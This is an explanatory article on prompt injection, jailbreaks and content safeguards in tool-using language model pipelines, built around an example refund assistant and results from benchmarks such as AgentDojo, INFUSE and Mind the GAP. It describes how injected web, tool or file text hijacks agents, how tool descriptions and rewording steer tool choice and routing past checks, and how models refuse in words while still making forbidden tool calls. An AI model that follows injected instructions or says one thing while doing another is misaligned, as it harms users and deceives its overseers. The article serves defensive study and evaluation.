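# Natural-language instructions and content safeguards in tool-using language model pipelines

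## How a tool-using pipeline works and where its safeguards sit

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text, but developers now connect models to other software, so a model's output can trigger a database search, a payment or an email. A pipeline is a program that connects a language model to tools, document search and other models, and passes text between them. Many developers call a pipeline an "agent" when the model also chooses the order of the steps.

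Almost everything that reaches the model in such a program is ordinary language, including the developer's instructions, the customer's message, and web pages returned by a search. Any of this text can affect what the pipeline does next, so developers add content safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful content or harmful use. Whether text alone can make a pipeline bypass these safeguards depends a good deal on where each one sits and what it inspects.

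A customer-support assistant for an online shop might have four tools, which let it search the shop's help pages, look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. This example is invented but typical. The sample code in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes support assistants with tools for searching a knowledge base, tracking an order and starting a refund.

### One request, from complaint to refund

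Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back on order 4417. The shop's program puts a system prompt and four tool definitions in front of that message before the model receives it. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are to be polite, refund damaged goods within 30 days, and pass anything above €100 to a member of staff. Each tool definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool takes. For the refund tool, these might be an order number and an amount. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training. They take up room in the model's input like any other text.

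The model now produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case it calls the look-up tool with the number 4417. The call has no effect until the shop's own program reads it, runs the matching code and fetches the order. The result (one kettle, €38, delivered six days ago) goes back to the model as more text. The model then calls for a search of the help pages for the rule on damaged goods, and the program adds the page it finds to the input. Next, the model calls the refund tool for €38, calls the email tool to send a confirmation, and writes a plain message telling the customer that the money is on its way. That last message contains no tool call, which is one of the signals that end the loop in OpenAI's agent toolkit. An error or a cap on the number of turns can also end it.

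Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this loop as two equations. The model $f$ produces the action at step $t$, either a tool call or a message:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $p$ is the user's message, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier actions with their results, and $M_t$ is stored memory, which in this account includes the system prompt. The outside world then responds:

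$$(E_t, \mathrm{obs}_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$E$ is the state of the systems that the tools touch, such as the order database, and $\mathrm{obs}_t$ is what the tools return. The "$\sim$" marks a random draw, so the same request can end differently on two runs. Every result joins the list that conditions the next action, so the help page that the assistant fetched at the second step contributes to the refund at the third.

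Security researchers do not trust all this text equally. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, gives full trust to the platform provider's system prompt, high trust to the developer's prompt and tool schemas, medium trust to the user's message, and none to tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages. Tool descriptions are disputed. The survey gives them no trust when they arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging in tools that other parties may run. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy and that only tool results are suspect. The difference matters a lot for a shop that borrows its tools, but hardly at all for one that wrote its own four. Both rankings describe how a model ought to weigh its input, and nothing in the first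 equation enforces them.

Larger deployments often add a router, a component (usually another model) that assigns each request to a branch, an agent or a different model. In OpenAI's sample code, a "triage" agent reads a customer's question about a delivery and hands the conversation to an order-management agent, which has the refund tool. The text of a request can therefore influence which tools are available before the pipeline calls any of them.

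### Where a safeguard can act

Some protection is inside the model, because developers train it to decline harmful requests. Every pipeline that uses the model inherits this training. But refusal is a learned tendency, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents that a model can refuse a request in its reply while also making the forbidden tool call.

A content filter is a classifier or rule, separate from the model, that inspects text or tool calls and blocks what it classes as harmful. The shop could run one filter on the customer's message before it reaches the model and another on the reply before it reaches the customer. Some products can also filter tool calls and tool results, though Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* still lists both options as previews.

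The program can check the model's tool call before running it. The check can be a simple rule, such as confirming that the order number is a number, or another model that reads the proposed call and the conversation so far. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether the action is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can then trigger a pause for a further check or for review by a person. In the shop's case, the help-page search would rate low and the refund tool would rate high. The email tool would probably also rate high, because a sent message can't be recalled.

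Other limits are outside the model. The payment system can reject any refund larger than the original price. The email tool can send only to the address on the order. A member of staff can approve large refunds, which OpenAI recommends until the developer has more confidence in the agent. OpenAI's guide to function calling also advises developers, "Don't make the model fill arguments you already know." The company presents this as a way to make tool use more reliable, not as a security measure, but it also limits what the model can do. If the customer has already picked order 4417 from a menu, the refund tool should get the order number from ordinary code rather than from the model, so that no wording in the model's input can redirect the refund to somebody else's order.

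Ji and colleagues sort defences against injected text into six techniques: detection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning, system design, runtime checking and policy enforcement. Their distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences is more useful for the shop. A classifier or a trained model is right some of the time, and how often can change with the wording. A €100 ceiling in the payment code applies whatever the customer wrote or the help page contains, but it checks only the amount, so it treats a deserved €38 refund the same as an undeserved one.

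### What a system may say and what it may do

Much of the writing on safeguards conflates limiting what a system may say with limiting what it may do with its tools. Safeguards on what a system says are meant to block abuse, leaked personal data, and instructions for making weapons. Developers first built them for chatbots and then carried them over to systems that act.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the transfer is a category error. Harmful content, in their account, is a function of the output alone. A defamatory paragraph is defamatory whoever asked for it, so a classifier can in principle learn to recognise it, and withholding the paragraph prevents the harm. A tool call is different. Write $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ for the authority that an action exercises and $A$ for the authority that the user granted. The action oversteps when

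$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

and $A$ appears nowhere in the text of the call. A request to refund €38 on order 4417 is a harmless string. It is the right action if the customer owns the order and the kettle is broken, and theft if not.

Li and Zhao split good conduct into three conditions: the action accomplishes what the user intended, it stays within the granted authority, and no attacker's instruction controls it. The usual score for an agent, which counts refusals of bad requests and compliance with good ones, does not measure the second condition. For example, two runs of the support assistant might both answer the question about the kettle, but one looks up a single order while the other pulls the customer's entire purchase history. They would get the same mark because both complied with a legitimate request.

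Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot build safe action into a model's weights and that enforcement has to happen outside the model, at the point where the program carries out the call. As stated, this seems too strong for the shop's case. The system prompt states the €100 limit and the customer's message names one order, so the model has evidence about what it may do, and training can make it heed that evidence more reliably. However, the model cannot verify the evidence. Li and Zhao also list as an open problem how to specify $A$ for open-ended tasks, and an outside check is only as good as that specification. The shop's case still supports the narrower claim that a safeguard that inspects only the words of a call lacks the facts that determine whether the call is allowed.

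The first aim still applies when a system acquires tools. Sending the confirmation email is an action, but the email is also text that could contain an insult or another customer's address. A content filter is the right safeguard against both, and Li and Zhao do not criticize such filters.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". The confusion causes practical problems because the attacker is a different person in each case.

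In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the system should refuse to everyone. For example, a person opens the shop's chat window and tries to get instructions for making a weapon. The shop knows who is typing, and the text arrives by the proper channel, but the objective is wrong. Siu and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the user's objective falls outside the set of objectives the system may ever pursue.

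Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its assigned task. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. Suppose the shop's help pages include public comments, and one comment leads the assistant to email order details to a stranger. The customer who asked about the kettle is harmed despite doing nothing wrong. Reading a page and sending an email are ordinary tasks for the assistant, and neither looks like forbidden content, so even a model that reliably refuses questions about weapons may have nothing to refuse here.

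Direct prompt injection is an intermediate case in which the user tries to override the developer, as when a customer persuades the assistant to ignore the shop's refund limit. The request is not harmful in itself, and a manager could make it legitimately. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) groups direct injection with jailbreaking for one purpose, because in both an authenticated user issues the command, whereas in indirect injection the command comes from someone with no right to instruct the system. *SoK* instead defines injection as overriding an application's or a user's instructions, so a trick played on a bare model with no such instructions can be a jailbreak but not an injection.

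A filter needs an exact definition of indirect injection because retrieved data is full of instructions that the system should follow, so it can't class them all as attacks. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe that sets an oven temperature; the shop's equivalent is a help page telling staff to ask for a photograph before refunding damaged goods. Under their definition, an instruction is an indirect injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's authorised objective. This covers the theft of order details but not the recipe. The definition is harder to apply than to state because it relies on oracle functions, idealised procedures that would reveal which piece of input caused an action and whether the action served the goal. Siu and colleagues do not claim that perfect versions can exist in practice.

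### Measuring attacks, and AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on injection is reported as two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. Either number alone is easy to game. For example, an assistant that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero on attacks that require a tool call, but it also fails every legitimate task that requires one.

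Many of these numbers come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated workplaces, each with working tools and made-up data. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 attacked cases.

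| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In an attacked case, the hostile text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email the agent must read to complete its task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated workplace to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the message. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present, and utility under attack, the share of attacked cases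 in which it solves the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations. Most of the growth is in Workspace, which has 14 attacker goals in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a maintained version in a public collection of model tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases on the original leaderboard, but in 31% when Inspect Evals ran the same model in its own implementation. An attack success rate depends on the program around the model, the tasks and the attack as well as the model itself, so comparisons across papers need some care.

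AgentDojo tests only injection. Benchmarks such as AgentHarm cover jailbreaks by testing whether the agent refuses or carries out an openly malicious request from the user. *StepGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard model, uses both benchmarks, and on AgentDojo it places the guard just before each tool call runs.

The choice of attack probably matters more than anything else in these tests. A fixed set of hostile texts does not adapt to the defence. In an adaptive test, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes, the attacker knows the defence and learns from each response what it blocks and what it misses. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the difference for an Anthropic model from October 2024 that had done well on AgentDojo.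 The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the Workspace tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The model is old, but the gap shows how much results can depend on the attacks used, and *AutoDojo* (2026) likewise finds that fixed tests overstate the protection that many current defences give.

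Repeated attempts also help an attacker. On a set of five attacker goals, CAISI found an average success rate of 57% for a single attempt and 80% when it allowed 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded almost every time. The lower figure of 80% fits CAISI's other finding that success rates differed widely between goals. An average can therefore hide the case that matters most to the shop, because sending a harmless email to a stranger and sending out a customer's files each count as one success.

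## How words in the input steer tool choice, retrieval and branching

Injected text can hijack an agent because a language model has no separate input for instructions. The shop's program takes the text it trusts, such as the system prompt, and the text it only wants the model to read, such as a help page with public comments, and joins them into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). If $p$ now stands for all the trusted text and $d$ for the data, the model computes

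$$F(p \,\|\, d)$$

where "$\|$" means that one text follows the other. The result is a probability for each possible next token. Developers can put headings or brackets around $d$, but those are tokens as well, and nothing in $F$ restricts $d$ to informing the answer.

Any word in the input can be steering text, meaning text that affects which tool, document or branch the pipeline uses, whether or not anyone meant it as an instruction. Most steering is harmless and necessary. For example, when a customer writes "cracked", the assistant should look for the page on damaged goods. Steering becomes a problem when a safeguard depends on which tool, document or branch is chosen, because the wording of a message, web page or tool description can then affect whether the safeguard runs.

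### The comparison with a database query

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever the customer types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. A customer who types part of a command instead of an order number can change what the database does. Bound parameters prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the customer's text separately, as the value for the gap. The command alone determines the operation, so the database treats the customer's text as a value however it is worded. In the notation above, the database computes something closer to $G_p(d)$, where $p$ alone fixes the operation $G_p$ and $d$ only supplies a value.

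In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting the same remedy for language models. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that bound parameters work because a database processes instructions and data differently. A model only predicts the next token, so no part of a prompt can be reserved for values alone. David C instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in this account a model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit the damage it can do and accept that some risk will remain.

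Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn a version of this argument into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a vector, and the word "refund" gets the same vector whether the shop or a stranger wrote it. Pant and colleagues ask how well any procedure could tell from such a vector whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

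$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of vectors for trusted and untrusted text. It is 1 if the distributions never overlap, so the two kinds of text can be sorted perfectly, and 0 if they are identical, so sorting is no better than chance. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared model can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if inputs with the same meaning always give it the same probabilities of refusing, calling a tool, choosing a branch or writing to memory.

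The theorem is a good reason to distrust any promise of perfect prevention, but its scope is limited. It proves an overlap only for the raw word vectors. Deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. The formula also doesn't give the size of the overlap, so the failure rate could be one in ten or one in ten million. The property is also weaker than safety, because a model that obeyed every plainly worded request on a web page could still have it, as long as it obeyed all paraphrases equally. The theorem does not apply to systems in which a program outside the model authorises tool calls, as in several of the separated designs.

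### Choosing a tool from its description

The model decides whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments based only on the conversation so far and the tool definitions. Developers often attach safeguards to particular tools, so this choice can determine which safeguard applies. In the shop, the refund tool has a high risk rating that triggers a check. If the shop also connected an outside payment service whose tool could return money but had no risk rating, a refund made through that tool would skip the check.

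Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a tool's description alone can change which tool a model picks. They took 258 test cases from a public benchmark of tool calling, each with a user request and the one tool that could fulfil it. They added a second tool to each case, identical except for an edited description. They tested each pair in both orders because order strongly affects the choice. Given two tools with the same description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second correctly.

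With the order of the tools balanced, the most effective single edit to a tool's description was a sentence asserting that the tool was the best for the job and should have priority. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. Faghih and colleagues then extended the comparison to ten models and 658 test cases, where the models used the tool with the assertive description in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained had a smaller effect (61.8% to 30.5%), and a more professional tone made almost no difference (46.6% to 44.0%).

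These experiments measured how models choose between tools that could both do the job, when only wording and order distinguish them. A description would have to be much more persuasive to make a model issue a refund when the customer asked for a delivery date. But near-duplicates are common once a developer connects tools from several suppliers, and accuracy scores don't reveal the effect. GPT-4.1 completed about 79% of the cases correctly with the assertive description in place, about the same as with two identical descriptions, so a developer watching only task success wouldn't notice that most of the calls had moved to another supplier's tool.

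A tool's description can sway the choice even when nobody intends harm. The guidelines for the Model Context Protocol recommend putting usage examples in descriptions, and across the ten models a tool with an example was chosen over the same tool without one by 53.2% to 31.5%. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats tool descriptions as part of the attack surface because they can bias a decision before any tool has returned a result. A filter that inspects only tool results would miss this influence.

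### Choosing what to read

In a pipeline with document search, wording matters both in the query and in the documents. The model turns the customer's message into a search query $q$. A common kind of search system converts the query and every stored passage $x_i$ into vectors $e(q)$ and $e(x_i)$, and ranks the passages by the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{score}(x_i) = \cos\bigl(e(q),\, e(x_i)\bigr)$$

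The program adds the few highest-scoring passages to the model's input. This step determines which facts and rules the input contains when the model acts.

Some of those rules may be safeguards. The shop's page on damaged goods includes a rule that staff must ask for a photograph before giving a refund. If a customer writes that the kettle "arrived cracked", the search will probably find that page. If the customer writes that it "wasn't what I hoped for", the search may return the general page on returns instead, and the model won't receive the rule about photographs. A safeguard written only in a document works only when the search finds it. The €100 limit is safer in this respect because it is in the system prompt, which the model receives every time. It is safer still if the payment code also enforces it.

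The retrieved passages then influence the next step. The score measures closeness of topic regardless of who wrote the passage, so a public comment about cracked kettles can rank as high as the shop's own policy. Once the comment is in the input, it is part of $d$ like everything else. Pant and colleagues write that such text can do harm by changing whether the model refuses and by leading to tool calls that the developer never authorised.

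### Choosing a branch from a label

A router typically outputs a label, and the program sends the request down the matching branch. A branch may have its own model, tools and filters, so the label can decide which safeguards apply to a request.

In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) built a customer-service agent much like the shop's. Its router keeps simple sessions on a fast path and moves complex ones to a slower path. Only the slower path has a verifier that checks each refund, cancellation or other change before the agent carries it out. The split is meant to avoid slowing down routine requests, and the router can escalate a session later if a complication comes up. In their main retail test, every task the router escalated was one they had marked as difficult. That shows the router didn't escalate easy tasks needlessly, but a safeguard depends more on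 how many difficult requests stayed on the fast path. The router also looks for complexity, such as several linked orders, and a fraudulent request can be simple. The customer's request for €38 for one kettle would probably never reach the verifier, even if it were fraudulent.

The router in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) can assign up to four labels to a question. Three of the available labels mean that the assistant should decline, and these take precedence over the ordinary ones. The program discards labels it doesn't recognise, and fixed rules can add a label that the model missed if the question contains explicit cues. This is a sensible precaution, but the rules also depend on wording, so a question phrased without the expected cues could get past both the model and the rules.

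How much does rewording change a router's choice? Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, tested this without any attacker. They rewrote each query in five ways, by adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, rearranging the syntax, paraphrasing the whole query and adding irrelevant context. For a query $q_i$ with $p$ rewrites $q_i^1, \ldots, q_i^p$, robustness is the share of rewrites that the router $\pi$ sends to the same model as the original:

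$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(q_i^j) = \pi(q_i)\bigr]$$

On a benchmark with 11 models to choose from, a router that was itself a prompted language model sent a rewritten request to the same model as the original about six times in ten. Its score ranged from 0.589 to 0.617 depending on the kind of rewrite, compared with about 0.09 for random choice. Huot and colleagues describe this router as stable because typing errors lowered its score about as much as full paraphrases did. The score is still poor for a safeguard, since about four rewrites in ten went to a different model. With a smaller pool of more distinct models, it rose to between 0.663 and 0.744.

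Routers that look up the most similar past queries did worse when the models in the pool had sharply separate specialisms. They were accurate on the original queries but fell almost to chance on the rewrites. Huot and colleagues explain that a small change of wording can move a query's vector across the border between two specialisms. The specialists were artificial, with sharper borders than real models would have, so the drop may be smaller in practice. The finding is also relevant to document search, which compares vectors in much the same way.

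*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) found far less fragility. With 30% of the characters in a query corrupted, routing accuracy fell by only 1.43 percentage points for a router based on text patterns, and by 0.96 to 1.16 points for routers based on sentence vectors. The two results are compatible because accuracy here depends on whether the chosen model can answer the question. If several models can answer it, a router may switch between them without losing accuracy. But if only one branch has a filter, the switch determines whether the filter is applied, and the accuracy score would not reflect that.

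Some companies use routers as safeguards, sending risky requests to whichever model handles them most safely. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found little benefit when the test requests came from categories the router had not seen in training. On a benchmark of harmful chat requests, in 82% to 91% of the test conditions, the router sent every new request to the same model a developer would have picked without a router. In tool use, the router also chooses a model from the user's request before any tool has returned anything, so it can't react to an injection that arrives later. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm on AgentDojo by at most two percentage points, partly because the safest system in their pool already failed in only 0.2% of scenarios.

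When work is routed between agents, the agents' descriptions of their own abilities can also steer it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows to look for failures that arise between agents. When routing relied on the agents' own claims, the work did not reach the one reviewer equipped with the relevant policy in 149 of 240 runs. This resembles the problem with tool descriptions, except that the component passed over here was the safeguard.

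### Training and marking

Developers can try to train a model to give less weight to untrusted text. The best-known approach is the "instruction hierarchy", which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. The model learns to put privileged instructions, such as the developer's, ahead of others. Other methods focus on the boundary between instructions and data. StruQ trains a model on inputs in which delimiters separate the two. Meta SecAlign, a family of open models from 2025, is trained to ignore instructions that appear in the data.

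Marking is the lighter alternative. The program puts labels around each piece of untrusted text, or alters the text in some recognisable way, and the prompt explains what the marks mean. But an attacker can write the same marks if they are ordinary text. *ASIDE* (2025) instead marks data inside the model by applying a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that "refund" in a help page no longer has the same vector as "refund" in the system prompt. An earlier method adds a learned offset to the data vectors. Because the program decides which tokens are data, an attacker can't forge this kind of mark by typing. The rotation removes the identical word vectors that Pant and colleagues' proof relies on, but the model still processes both kinds of text together and has to learn from training what the rotation should mean.

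### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these remedies on the same benchmark, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Its 40 tasks include fixing a bug and writing documentation, and its 56 attacks have goals ranging from stealing passwords to installing malicious software. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without any defence, the attacker succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to fixed checks for evidence such as a changed file. The judge probably counted too few successes, because in a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had gone along with the attack.

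The rate varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, at 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending cap cut many of its runs short. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3% and still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step in the task and carried out both, so a user who checked only whether the task was complete would not have noticed the attack.

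INFUSE records 12 surfaces through which text can reach the agent, including ordinary files, configuration files, logs, error messages and command output. An attacker can plant text in file names, file contents, configuration files, command output or archives. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a success rate for each surface, so it is unclear whether, for example, an error message is more dangerous than a document. The nearest substitute is their results by task, which show that attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing task and 49.9% on a file organisation task, but only 4.6% on an image processing task. In five high-rate tasks that they examined more closely, the instructions told the agent that it must read material in its environment, and the agent explored before acting. This is a plausible explanation for the high rates, but it is unconfirmed because they did not examine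 a matching group of low-rate tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their main comparison of defences on five models and the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable, which is why the starting rate is so high. They tested Meta SecAlign separately, against the Llama models it derives from.

| Defence in INFUSE | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says to follow only the bracketed task, with a reminder after every result | 58.2% | 14.3% |
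| Labels around each piece of text the agent reads | 58.2% | 25.7% |
| Paraphrase of the text to remove commands | 58.2% | 41.9% |
| Separate filter model (two tested) | 58.2% | 43.8% and 44.0% |
| Meta SecAlign, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

A plain instruction in the prompt did best in the main comparison, cutting attacks by about the same proportion as retraining the larger Llama model did. Its effect on legitimate work was inconsistent. Under attack, the share of user tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Google's smaller Gemma-3-12B. Paraphrasing made two of the five models slightly more vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two designs that restrict an agent's commands from outside the model, and neither measurably reduced attacks. They limit that conclusion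 to their own adaptations, which had to judge free-form shell commands instead of structured tool calls.

I would not rank the defences confidently on these numbers. Several were tested on seven tasks, while the baseline for some models covered ten. More importantly, the attacks were a fixed, handwritten set that nobody adapted to the defence. The program around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same underlying models, only 22.4% succeeded again.

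### Rendering text as an image

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) proposed a stranger remedy and tested it much harder. Their program converts every tool result into an image of black text on a white background before passing it to the model. The system prompt, tool schemas and user's message remain text.

The idea comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave six models two harmless requests that no single answer could satisfy, such as to reply in French and to reply in German, with one request as text and the other as an image. Each model followed nearly all image instructions when they came alone, so the models could read them. When the two requests conflicted, however, the models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image.

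Zhang and colleagues then tested the defence on AgentDojo, first with seven fixed attack templates and then with adaptive attacks on its banking tasks. The adaptive attacks came from two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on them. Zhang and colleagues pooled every attack that worked at least once, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked on it.

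| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Adaptive attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

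Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked almost immune to fixed attacks, and rendering seemed to add nothing. Against adaptive attacks, the undefended model failed almost every time, and rendering prevented most of those failures. Rendering helped the two strongest models in the table only slightly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite hardly at all.

Rendering text as images reduces performance only slightly on conversational work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models completed between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks. On a benchmark of software repairs, one model was unaffected and the other two lost 9 and 10 points. A code edit has to match the original exactly, so a single misread character can make it fail. The shop would face the same risk with order numbers, since a model that misreads 4417 as 4471 may refund the wrong customer. The defence also doesn't help with text that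 is already an image, such as a scanned receipt.

Whether the protection against image attacks will last depends on how developers train future models. Zhang and colleagues trace it to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests, because that stage uses mostly text. In the open model Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised that of image attacks only from zero to 4.8%. When they trained three open models further on harmless instructions in image form, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots may well receive similar training routinely.

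## Why a refusal in words may not stop a tool call

Refusal is another habit that models learn mostly from text. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its alignment data for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents.

A single turn by the model can contain both words and a tool call. The program shows the words to the customer and carries out the call, ordinarily without comparing the two. Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant for the delivery address on a stranger's order. The assistant might write that it can't share other customers' details and, in the same turn, call the look-up tool with the stranger's order number. The program would fetch the order. The harm might stop there, because the address would have reached the model but not the person asking. If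 the assistant had called the refund tool instead, the program would have sent the money despite the written refusal.

### What the GAP benchmark measures

*Mind the GAP*, by the independent researchers Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira, measures how often a model refuses in words but still makes a forbidden tool call. In February 2026 they tested six leading models as assistants in six regulated settings: drug trials, finance, schools, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each setting had four or five simulated tools, some planted personal data and a list of forbidden calls. Most requests were for data the assistant should not access, made either directly or with manipulation techniques from earlier benchmarks. The rest were legitimate and served as a control. The test produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with a forbidden request.

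For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempts. The main measure, TC-safe, is 1 if that set is empty and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{TC-safe}(x) = \mathbf{1}[F(x) = \emptyset]$$

A run is T-safe, meaning safe in its text, if the model's final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data. The other two measures combine words and calls:

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{T-safe}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x)$$

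$$\text{LEAK}(x) = \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x) \wedge \text{pii}(x)$$

Here $\text{pii}(x)$ means that planted personal data appears in the reply. GAP covers runs in which the model refused in words but attempted a forbidden call, and LEAK covers runs in which it attempted a forbidden call and included the personal data in its reply. No run can count as both. A low GAP rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero.

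Cartagena and Teixeira used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and text patterns to detect refusals, so the scores don't depend on a language model's judgement. When they checked the text scores against those of a model acting as judge, the two agreed 97.1% of the time.

### What the system prompt changed

Each request ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The second added a paragraph telling the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The third encouraged the model to call tools early and often.

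| Model | TC-safe, neutral prompt | TC-safe, safety paragraph | TC-safe, tools encouraged | TC-safe, neutral prompt, only runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |

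The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. Adding the safety paragraph to the neutral prompt raised the share of safe runs by 15 to 42 points. That's a large gain for a few sentences, so the shop should include them. But it also means that much of the models' caution came from text in the input, and other text there can counteract it.

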